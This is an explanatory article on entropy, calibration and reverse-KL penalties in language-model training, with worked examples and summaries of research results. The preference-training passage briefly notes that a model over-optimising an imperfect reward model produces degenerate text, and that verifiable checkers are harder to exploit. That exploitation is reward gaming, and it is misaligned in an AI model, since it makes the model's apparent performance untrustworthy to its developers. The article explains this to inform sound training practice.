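# Lowering the Entropy of Language Model Predictions: Effects on Confidence, Calibration and Closeness to a Reference Model

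## Entropy, calibration and the reference model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The model generates text by drawing one token from this distribution, adding it to the text and repeating. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further before release, to follow instructions or solve problems, and this often concentrates the next-token distribution on a few choices. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, and it is low when most of the probability is on a few tokens.

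A model that puts its probability on right answers is more useful than one that scatters it. But concentrating probability can make the model's answers less varied. It can also stop the probabilities from matching how often the model is right, so users can no longer rely on them to judge when to trust it. Many developers therefore penalise the model during training for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy made before that training began. It is still unclear how much harm low entropy does and how much of that harm the penalty prevents.

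### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of the network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the input is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The exponentials are 6, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

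Temperature is a number T that divides every score before the softmax. The table gives the result for three temperatures, rounded to two places.

| | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1.79 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Sydney | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 0.59 | 0.90 | 1.04 |

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution by moving probability toward tokens that were already likely. A temperature above 1 flattens it. Neither changes how the tokens rank by probability. Temperature also leaves the network's weights unchanged. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that temperature acts when the model generates text, whereas an entropy term in the training objective changes the model itself.

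### Entropy and log loss

The surprise of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. At T = 1 it is 0.51 for "Canberra", 1.20 for "Sydney" and 2.30 for "Melbourne". Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution under itself:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

For three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. When V tokens share the probability equally, entropy reaches its maximum of log V, which is 1.10 nats for three tokens.

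The entropy of a whole response is easy to confuse with the entropy of a token. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with random rewards, distinguishes three entropies: the average per token, the entropy of the full response, which adds up over the tokens, and the entropy over final answers. A model can word one answer in many ways, so the entropy over final answers can be near zero while the other two are not. None of the three measures whether the likely answers are correct. If the example model gave 0.6 to "Sydney" and 0.3 to "Canberra", its entropy would still be 0.90.

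Log loss, which many papers call cross-entropy, is the average negative log probability that a model gives to real text or right answers. Suppose that in real text the three tokens follow the prompt in the proportions 6 to 3 to 1. The model at T = 1 then has a log loss of 0.90, equal to its entropy. At T = 0.5 the entropy drops to 0.59 but the log loss rises to 1.02, because "Melbourne" still occurs one time in ten and its negative log probability is now 3.83. Flattening the distribution also raises the log loss, to 0.94 at T = 2. This pattern follows from an identity given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which is that log loss equals the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence (defined below) from the data to the model. Training cannot change the entropy of the data, so log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real proportions.

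### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its top answer. An evaluator can estimate it from the token probabilities, from how often repeated samples agree, or from a number the model writes in its response, and these estimates can differ. The example below uses token probabilities.

The effect of lower entropy on calibration depends on the model's initial calibration and on whether accuracy changes with confidence. For example, suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the possible answers on each of 100 questions. If its top answer is right on 60 of them, the model is calibrated. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises its confidence to 0.78 but doesn't change its top answers, so it becomes overconfident by 18 percentage points. If the top answer is instead right on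 78 questions, the original model is underconfident, and the same temperature change makes it calibrated.

### The two directions of KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because it averages over only the first distribution. Reverse KL, written KL(model || ref), averages over the trained model's outputs and grows when the model gives probability to outputs that are unlikely under the reference. Forward KL, KL(ref || model), averages over the reference's outputs and grows when the model drops outputs that the reference would produce. These names follow Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training after the base model, but *Probe with Participation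 Trophies* uses "forward KL" for KL(model || ref).

If the distribution at T = 1 is the reference and the one at T = 0.5 is the trained model, reverse KL is 0.09 nats and forward KL is 0.12. The difference is small, but it grows as the trained model's probability for one option approaches zero. If the trained model gives "Melbourne" a probability of 0.001 and the other two cities split the rest two to one, reverse KL is still only 0.10, while forward KL is 0.37. If "Melbourne" has a probability of exactly zero, reverse KL is 0.11 and forward KL is infinite. A penalty on reverse KL therefore does little to stop the model from dropping rare answers.

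Reverse KL distinguishes between models that are equally certain of different answers. A model that always answers "Canberra" and one that always answers "Melbourne" both have zero entropy, but the first has a reverse KL of 0.51 and the second 2.30.

### Two opposite practices with one name

"Entropy regularisation" can mean pushing entropy down or pushing it up, and papers on language models use it for both.

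In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio lowered the entropy of classifiers' predictions by training on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The loss was the ordinary log loss on the labelled examples plus λ times the entropy of the classifier's predictions on the unlabelled ones. The method assumes that if the classes are well separated, a good classifier should be confident almost everywhere and the boundary between classes should run where examples are sparse. On artificial data with two classes, its error averaged 14.1% over 75 set-ups, compared with 14.9% for the same classifier without the unlabelled examples and 10.4% for one that had every label. It helped most where the classes barely overlapped. When the researchers assigned labels that cut across the clusters in the data, their tuning procedure set λ close to zero and the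 advantage disappeared. The experiments measured error rates, not whether the confident predictions were calibrated.

In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), by contrast, discouraged confident predictions by subtracting a multiple of the entropy from the log loss. They called this term a confidence penalty and used it to reduce overfitting, since putting all the probability on one class is often a symptom of overfitting. On Penn Treebank, a standard test of word prediction, the penalty reduced perplexity (the exponential of log loss) from 78.4 to 74.7. In English-to-German translation, it gave no further improvement when the network already used dropout, another method for reducing overfitting. Pereyra and colleagues also observed that the penalty amounts to KL(model || uniform), a reverse KL penalty whose reference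 gives every option the same probability.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, also uses an entropy bonus in the reward to raise entropy. The bonus keeps the model trying alternatives before it settles, and Pereyra and colleagues trace its use to work by Williams and Peng in 1991. The bonus's value for language models is less certain, since *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* cites strong results both with and without it. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) returns to lowering entropy, penalising high entropy while a model learns from verified demonstrations.

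One convention for signs keeps these apart. Write the quantity that training minimises as

loss = task loss + λ H(model) + β KL(model || ref)

where the task loss is a log loss or the negative of a reward. A positive entropy weight λ lowers entropy, as in Grandvalet and Bengio's work, and a negative λ raises it. The confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues carries a weight that they call β, which here becomes λ = −β and has nothing to do with the KL weight. An entropy bonus α, as in *SAGE* (2026), becomes λ = −α; combined with a KL penalty, such a bonus smooths the whole distribution without favouring any particular answer.

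### The stages of training and the frozen reference

Recipes differ between laboratories, and several now end by merging specialist models into one, but four stages recur.

Pretraining produces the base model by adjusting a network's weights to lower the log loss on each next token in a very large body of text. Log loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match real proportions, so pretraining pushes the model toward calibration on tokens. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy.

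Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer prompts by again lowering the log loss, now on good responses that the developer has collected. OpenAI used about ten thousand examples at this stage for InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, and the later open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million. Lambert shows that lowering this loss is equivalent to minimising KL(data || model), the forward KL divergence with the training data in place of the reference model. The loss therefore penalises the model for giving low probability to any kind of answer that is common in the data.

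Preference training targets qualities such as clarity, which can't be checked against a correct answer. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning raises the score that the reward model gives. Training maximises the reward minus β times the reverse KL from a frozen reference, usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. The penalty is included because the reward model is imperfect, and a model that optimises too hard against it can produce repeated text, sudden changes of language or strings of special characters.

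Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known result, or runs tests on code, and typically returns 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A common algorithm for this stage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced with a trained reward model to score the answers. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer an advantage, which applies to all its tokens. If one answer in four is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, so training makes the tokens of the right answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.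 GRPO therefore depends on variety among the samples, which training can also reduce.

GRPO uses two earlier copies of the model. One is the recent version that generated the current batch of answers. GRPO refreshes this copy constantly and limits the size of each step by clipping updates that move too far from it. The other is the reference model, which stays frozen for much longer and limits how far the model moves in total. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and put the reverse KL penalty directly into the loss with a weight of 0.04. In a variant with repeated rounds, it reset the reference to the current model at the start of each one. Lambert names Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among the many later reasoning models whose developers removed the KL penalty as training runs grew longer and checkers proved harder to exploit than reward models.

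Penalizing a model for diverging from a reference model predates large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory, and applied it to a network that composed melodies. They first trained the network to predict the next note, then used reinforcement learning to impose rules of music theory, which they did not consider a full account of good music. A fixed copy of the original network served as the prior, and the objective was the reward minus KL(model || prior). Listeners rated the new melodies more pleasing than those of the original network.

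Jaques and colleagues also tried a simpler scheme that only rewarded notes with high probability under the fixed copy. The best policy under that scheme always picks a single note. In the three-token example, it would always answer "Canberra", the least surprising token under the reference. Reverse KL avoids this because it equals the average surprise under the reference minus the model's entropy. The anchor therefore includes an entropy bonus, which a positive λ counteracts.

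### Three questions

The trade-off between low entropy, calibration and closeness to a reference divides into three questions, which a single training run can easily blur.

One question is whether lower entropy harms calibration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that calibration was worse when token entropy collapsed more severely during RLVR, and that performance could keep improving without a loss of entropy. The link between entropy and calibration is only an association, because the same training lowers entropy and changes accuracy. The 100-question example shows that sharpening alone can improve or worsen calibration.

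A model with lower entropy than its reference must differ from it, since identical models have the same entropy. How far it moves depends on where the probability goes. Two equally certain models can be 0.51 and 2.30 nats from the reference, depending on which answer each one favors. A model can also move away from its reference without any change in entropy. Swapping the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney" leaves the entropy at 0.90 nats but puts the model 0.21 nats from the reference.

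The last question is whether penalizing distance from the reference model limits both effects. A strong enough reverse KL penalty necessarily keeps the model close to the reference, but it penalizes the model only slightly for dropping rare answers. Its effect on calibration depends on the reference, because a model kept close to a badly calibrated reference will tend to stay badly calibrated.

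## Measuring confidence and calibration before training

A developer who plans to lower a model's entropy first needs to measure the model's calibration. Without that baseline, the developer can't tell whether a calibration error found after training came from the training or from the starting model. The baseline needs separate measurements for different kinds of task, because the same base model can be well calibrated when it answers a trivia question and badly calibrated when it writes a long text.

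### Tokens, texts and meanings

Token entropy is the easiest quantity to measure, since the network outputs the whole next-token distribution at every step. At step t of a response it is

H_t = average of −Σ p(v | earlier tokens) log p(v | earlier tokens)

where v runs over the vocabulary and the average covers many prompts and the model's own earlier tokens. Trajectory entropy is the entropy of the complete response. For a response of T tokens,

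H(response) = average of −log p(response) = H_1 + H_2 + … + H_T

A response of 1,000 tokens with an average token entropy of 0.9 nats has a trajectory entropy of 900 nats. Trajectory entropy therefore changes when training makes responses longer or shorter, even if average token entropy stays the same.

Nobody can compute trajectory entropy by listing every response, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. The simplest estimate samples some responses and averages their negative log probabilities. This estimate is correct on average but noisy. In the example of the three Australian cities, one draw gives 0.51, 1.20 or 2.30 nats, although the entropy is 0.90. A less noisy estimate adds up the exact token entropies along each sampled response, which in this example gives 0.90 on every draw. This replaces a random value with its average, a technique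 called Rao–Blackwellisation. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) develops a Rao–Blackwellised estimator for the entropy of possible continuations during generation, because plain sampling was too noisy.

Neither entropy takes account of meaning. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" 30% of the time, "It's Canberra" 30% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time. The likeliest response is "Sydney", but the likeliest answer is Canberra, with a probability of 0.6. Semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to groups of responses with the same meaning:

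H(meanings) = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the total probability of all the responses in group c. In this example the entropy is 1.09 nats over wordings and 0.67 over meanings.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence as the probability of the largest group, which they called semantic confidence. They estimated it by sampling 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and taking the share that gave the most common answer. For mathematics, a program extracted the final answers, and for other questions a second language model grouped the responses by meaning. With 50 samples, an estimate of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the method is more informative about a large set of questions than about any one of them.

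The wording of a question also affects these estimates. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared six answers to one wording with one answer to each of six paraphrases, using trivia and search questions. Sampling across paraphrases made uncertainty better at predicting which answers were right, without reducing accuracy. A comparison of a model before and after training should therefore use the same prompts both times.

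### Scores for calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70% of them right. It gives another 40 with a confidence of 0.5 and gets half of them right. The 60 answers contribute 0.6 × 0.2 and the 40 contribute nothing, so the ECE is 0.12.

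ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. Positive calibration error counts only overconfidence:

positive calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) max(0, confidence_b − accuracy_b)

In this example, ECE and positive calibration error are both 0.12. If the model got 60% of the 40 less confident answers right, its ECE would rise to 0.16 but its positive calibration error would stay at 0.12. The difference between the two measures matters when a developer is about to lower entropy, because sharpening can correct only underconfidence.

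A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 62% of the time and its confidence is 0.62 on every answer, its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the wrong answers. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. The Brier score reflects both separation and calibration. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

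The table applies all four scores to the 100 answers above, then to the same answers after two changes to the confidences.

| | Original confidences | 0.9 lowered to 0.7 | 0.62 for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.226 | 0.236 |

Lowering the confidence of 0.9 to 0.7 removes the calibration error and leaves AUROC unchanged, because the confidences stay in the same order. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.62 also removes the calibration error, but confidence then no longer separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

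A model with a low ECE states confidences that are accurate on average, but they can still be a poor guide to which of its answers are right. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, two smaller OpenAI models, on a dataset about humour in edited headlines. The models' numerical confidence ratings had an ECE of 0.329 for GPT-5-mini and 0.270 for GPT-5-nano. Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from stated confidence to accuracy, cut these to 0.031 and 0.008. But the Brier scores fell only to 0.235 and 0.233, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always saying 50%.

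Some papers, including one by Cox and colleagues, use the word "calibration" for AUROC, but a model can have a perfect AUROC and a very poor ECE. For example, if a model is right half the time, with a confidence of 0.99 in every right answer and 0.98 in every wrong one, its AUROC is 1 and its ECE is close to 0.5.

ECE also depends on how the evaluator forms the groups. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used ten groups with equal numbers of answers. Nakkiran and colleagues used a smoothed version that replaces the groups with a moving average. Small differences in ECE between papers may therefore come from the method of calculation.

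ECE can also fall merely because accuracy rises, which is a more serious problem for anyone tracking a training run. If a model is overconfident in every group, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so it can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that puts a probability of 1 on every answer has an ECE of 0.40 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.20 when it is right 80% of the time, even though its confidence hasn't changed. When Nakkiran and colleagues plotted this limit for the overconfident models they tested, they found little relation between accuracy and calibration error beyond what the limit imposes. Reinforcement learning often raises accuracy, so a developer should record accuracy, average confidence and AUROC alongside ECE.

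### Short answers from base models

Evidence that pretraining produces calibrated models predates chatbots. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested two early pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa, on three tasks, including paraphrase detection and commonsense reasoning. Both models were calibrated on data similar to their training data, and on less similar data their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than the baselines'.

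Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave multiple-choice questions to larger base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and measured confidence as the probability of each option's letter. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size and with example questions in the prompt. For good calibration, the prompt had to list the options before the model chose one. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

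The same researchers measured confidence in open-ended answers by showing the model an answer it had generated, asking whether the answer was true or false, and recording the token probability of "true". This probability was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% without examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with 20 examples.

Pretraining scores only a base model's token predictions, so it is less obvious why the model should be calibrated over the meanings of open-ended answers. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that if it were miscalibrated, an easy change would lower its log loss. Suppose the model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7. Its average log loss on whether the top answer is right is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3, or 0.696 nats. Scaling down the probabilities of all wordings of the top answer until they total 0.6, and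 scaling up everything else to compensate, would lower the loss to 0.673. Because pretraining minimizes log loss, a well-trained base model should already reflect this correction.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved part of this argument: semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type lowers the log loss. The rest is a conjecture with partial proofs. It depends on two assumptions, that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn and that this adjustment is easy to learn. The second assumption can fail because a language model generates one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, before it has produced any answer. It can do this only if it can already predict how its answers will be distributed. Such a prediction is plausible for a question about the capital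 of France, but much less so for a long calculation.

The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer immediately, but does not predict it for models that reason first or have gone through reinforcement learning. To test this, the researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions. Each model answered either in a word or phrase or in a full sentence, and the mathematics questions were also tested with step-by-step reasoning.

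Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size, but they measured token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, so the two results don't conflict.

To test the proposed mechanism more directly, the researchers gave five Qwen2.5 base models a small amount of extra training to predict the distribution of their own final answers from the question alone. The test covered all three styles of response on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Calibration error was low where the models learned to predict their own answers well and high where they could not, which was mostly with step-by-step reasoning. This is a correlation over 15 combinations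 of model and style, but it matches the theory's prediction, which did not require knowing the correct answers.

The theory covers only questions that resemble the pretraining data, so failures would be expected on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that common text often answers wrongly. It also applies only to confidence measured from repeated samples, not to the numbers a model gives when asked how sure it is.

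### When base models are underconfident

The base models in these tests were calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately, but step-by-step reasoning made them underconfident on the same problems. On GSM8K, the most common answer among 50 samples was almost always right, but many individual samples were wrong. If 30 of the 50 samples agree on the right answer, semantic confidence is 0.6, while the accuracy of the most common answer may be close to 100%. Lower entropy could improve calibration here by making the samples agree more often.

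Long texts have a similar excess of randomness, which researchers measure without asking whether any answer is right. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of its own texts equals its log loss on human texts:

average of −log p(model's text) = average of −log p(human text)

This definition comes from ordinary calibration, with log loss replacing the score for a right or wrong answer. Entropy is what the model's expected log loss would be if its distribution were correct, and it is compared with the model's actual log loss. By this definition, the three-city model is calibrated at T = 1, overconfident at T = 0.5, where its entropy is below its log loss, and underconfident at T = 2, where its entropy is above it.

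The idea comes from Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. They found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a log loss of 3.17 nats per token on human text (a perplexity of 23.7), but that the entropy of its own long texts was 4.11 nats per token (equivalent to a perplexity of 61.2). This gap grows as the generated text gets longer. During pretraining the model predicts the next token of a human text, but during generation it continues from its own earlier tokens, including its mistakes. Braverman and colleagues proved that a model with a very small average error per token can still have a large gap between entropy and log loss in long texts.

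The problem persists in larger models. Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a human text and generated up to 1,024 more. Log loss on the human texts stayed flat or fell slightly from the beginning of the text to the end, while the entropy of the generated texts kept rising.

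The researchers then fitted the gap between entropy and log loss to a power of model size. The exponent was around −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and around −0.3 for code. A model ten times larger would therefore have a gap about 11% smaller on prose and 50% smaller on code. The gap shrank somewhat faster with size in newer model families than in older ones, with exponents of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code.

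Cao and colleagues suggest that when a model generates a word or idea that appeared only once in its training data, it may not have learned how to continue, so the rest of the text becomes more random. More training data provides more examples of familiar items but also introduces new rare ones. In a simple statistical model where an item's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^k, the chance of generating an item that appeared once among m training tokens shrinks as m^(1/k − 1). The exponent is close to zero for the stories and Wikipedia articles, where k is close to 1, and −0.33 for the code, where k is 1.5. These predictions are close to the measured exponents, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

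This excess entropy is compatible with the claim that pretraining leaves no easy improvement unused, provided that the improvement needed for long texts is hard to learn. The model would have to estimate, at each token, how random the rest of its text will be.

### Lowering entropy without raising log loss

The usual remedy for incoherent long texts is to lower the temperature or exclude unlikely tokens. When Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to between 0.95 and 0.8, entropy fell but log loss rose. The model wrote more coherently, but it gave less probability to some of what people write. They also use log loss on human text to measure diversity, because a model scores well only if it covers the full range of human text.

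In principle a different kind of temperature avoids this cost. Ordinary temperature adjusts each next-token distribution separately. Braverman and colleagues instead raise the probability of each complete text to a power and rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

q_a(text) = q(text)^(1+a) / Z

where q is the original model and Z is the sum of q(text)^(1+a) over every possible text. A positive a sharpens the distribution. The log loss of the new model is (1 + a) times the average surprise of human text under q, plus log Z. Its entropy is given by the same expression, with the new model's own text in place of human text. The slope of the log loss with respect to a is the difference between those two average surprises. At the value of a that minimises the log loss, the slope is zero, so the averages are equal and entropy equals log loss. The new log loss can't be higher than the old one,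 because a = 0 would give back the original model.

This adjustment is impractical because Z is a sum over every possible text. Cao and colleagues proved that an approximation can work one token at a time. It changes the probability of each candidate token v to

new p(v) ∝ exp[(1 + a) log p(v) − a F(v)]

where F(v) is the entropy of everything that would follow if the model chose v. Suppose two candidates are equally likely, but the text would have 2 nats of entropy after one of them and 5 nats after the other. With a = 0.1, their probabilities become 0.57 and 0.43. Ordinary temperature would leave them equal, because it ignores what comes next.

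The procedure works backwards from the last token. At each position it chooses the value of a that minimises log loss, then fits a predictor of future entropy for use at the position before. The theorem assumes that a learning algorithm can predict future entropy with a small average error δ. If each choice of a also leaves a slope of at most ε, the gap between entropy and log loss over T tokens is at most 2Tδ plus ε times the sum of the values of 1 + a. The log loss is no higher than the original model's.

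The theorem shows that a model with too much entropy can have its entropy lowered without losing coverage of human text. It does not justify lowering entropy below log loss, and it does not apply to training with an entropy term, which does not search for the value that minimises log loss. Cao and colleagues describe their procedure as impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

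Ahmed and Singh have since built a related practical method, EPIC, which estimates future entropy over a limited number of tokens and for only a few candidates at each step. They prove that the underlying adjustment does not raise log loss when its strength is set to minimise that loss. In tests on creative writing, summaries and grade-school mathematics, EPIC did better than three standard methods that exclude unlikely tokens. It works during generation and does not change the model's weights.

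### What post-training changes

Most developers who run reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks start with a model whose calibration earlier post-training has already changed. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to be helpful and harmless. It appeared very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. With two options, that temperature turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.76. Since the same temperature worked on all three evaluations, RLHF seems to have made the model too confident by a fairly uniform amount, without disrupting how it ranked the answers by likelihood. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature can't fix.

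OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) became the other standard reference for this pattern. Nakkiran and colleagues cite it as evidence that base models are calibrated on next tokens and that RLHF often harms calibration on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI also reported that post-training, despite reducing calibration, made GPT-4 more factual and better at behaving as its developers wanted.

Models can differ widely in calibration even on the same test. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers it gave an average probability of 0.96. When the older GPT-3.5 was about as confident, it was right only 55% of the time.

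Nakkiran and colleagues later found the same pattern in open-ended answers. Many of the instruction-tuned models they tested were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise log loss and DPO does not. But with only one family of models, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the objective from that of the preference data.

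Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning also reverses the error in long texts. It lowered entropy and raised log loss, and the largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy where their base models had too much. The effect grew with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, but not consistently in the other families. Some of the rise in log loss may have little to do with lost variety. The models had to continue Wikipedia articles and stories written by people, and a model trained to write like an assistant will predict such texts less well even if its own answers remain varied.

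These results explain why studies that start from a post-trained model and test it on contest mathematics often find a large ECE before their own training begins. Such a model is likely to be overconfident already, and step-by-step reasoning removes the conditions under which pretraining produces calibration. Hard problems also lower accuracy, so the gap between confidence and accuracy can be large. If a model is right on 25% of the problems with an average confidence of 0.85, its ECE is at least 0.60. The nearest direct evidence comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who tested instruction-tuned models with step-by-step reasoning on two mathematics datasets. The models were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mainly of competition-level problems, and underconfident on the easier GSM8K.

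The choice of confidence measure can add to the error. Once a model has written out a solution that ends in "so x = 12", it will probably give the token "12" a probability close to 1 in its final answer, whether or not the solution is correct. That probability mostly reflects whether the answer follows from the solution. Sampling several complete solutions can reveal disagreement that this probability doesn't show. A developer should therefore measure the starting model, and if possible its base model, with the same confidence measure, prompts and problems that will be used after training.

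## What an entropy term and a reverse KL penalty do together

After measuring the starting model, a developer can use a short calculation to predict how a given entropy weight λ and KL weight β would change it. For many settings, the two terms together have the same effect as changing the reference model's temperature.

### The optimum without a reward

Let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives to output y, which can be a token, a short answer or a complete response. Without the task loss, training minimises

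λ H(π) + β KL(π || ref)

The KL divergence splits into two parts, an identity that Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use to study mode collapse:

KL(π || ref) = −H(π) − Σ π(y) log ref(y)

The last term, including its minus sign, is the average surprise of the model's outputs under the reference. Substituting the identity into the objective gives

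−(β − λ) H(π) − β Σ π(y) log ref(y)

A positive λ therefore cancels part of the entropy bonus in the KL penalty, while the term that favors outputs likely under the reference keeps its full weight β.

Suppose that β is greater than λ. The probabilities must sum to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier ν enforces this. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

(β − λ)(log π(y) + 1) − β log ref(y) + ν = 0

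Apart from the two logarithms, everything in this equation is the same for all outputs. So log π(y) equals β/(β − λ) times log ref(y), plus a constant, and the optimum is

π*(y) = ref(y)^(β/(β − λ)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the reference at temperature

T = 1 − λ/β

The objective equals (β − λ)[KL(π || π*) − log Z]. Only the KL divergence depends on π, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the minimum. Doubling both weights leaves the optimum unchanged because T depends only on their ratio.

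The same objective can be written as λ times the average surprise under the reference plus (β − λ) KL(π || ref), because that average surprise equals H(π) + KL(π || ref). Lowering entropy is therefore equivalent to rewarding outputs for being likely under the reference while weakening the KL penalty from β to β − λ. Tomihari and Sato (2026) start from this form in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, with log ref(y) as the reward and a KL weight of b. Their optimum is proportional to ref(y)^(1 + 1/b), which matches the formula above when λ = 1 and β = 1 + b.

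### The threshold at β = λ

As λ rises toward β, the temperature falls toward zero. At β = λ the entropy terms cancel, leaving only the average surprise under the reference, which is lowest when all the probability is on the reference's top choice. Jaques and colleagues encountered this case when they rewarded a melody model only for notes that were likely under a fixed copy of the model.

When β is below λ, the objective penalises both entropy and surprise under the reference model. Always giving the reference's top choice minimises both, so the optimum stays the same however far λ exceeds β. If β is zero, the reference has no influence, and every model that always gives a single answer scores equally well.

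Below the threshold, training can also get stuck on a bad answer. Suppose a model always gives one unlikely answer, and training moves a small probability ε to a better one. Entropy rises by roughly ε log(1/ε), but average surprise falls only in proportion to ε. For a small enough ε, the rise outweighs the fall and the objective gets worse, so every single-answer model is a local minimum.

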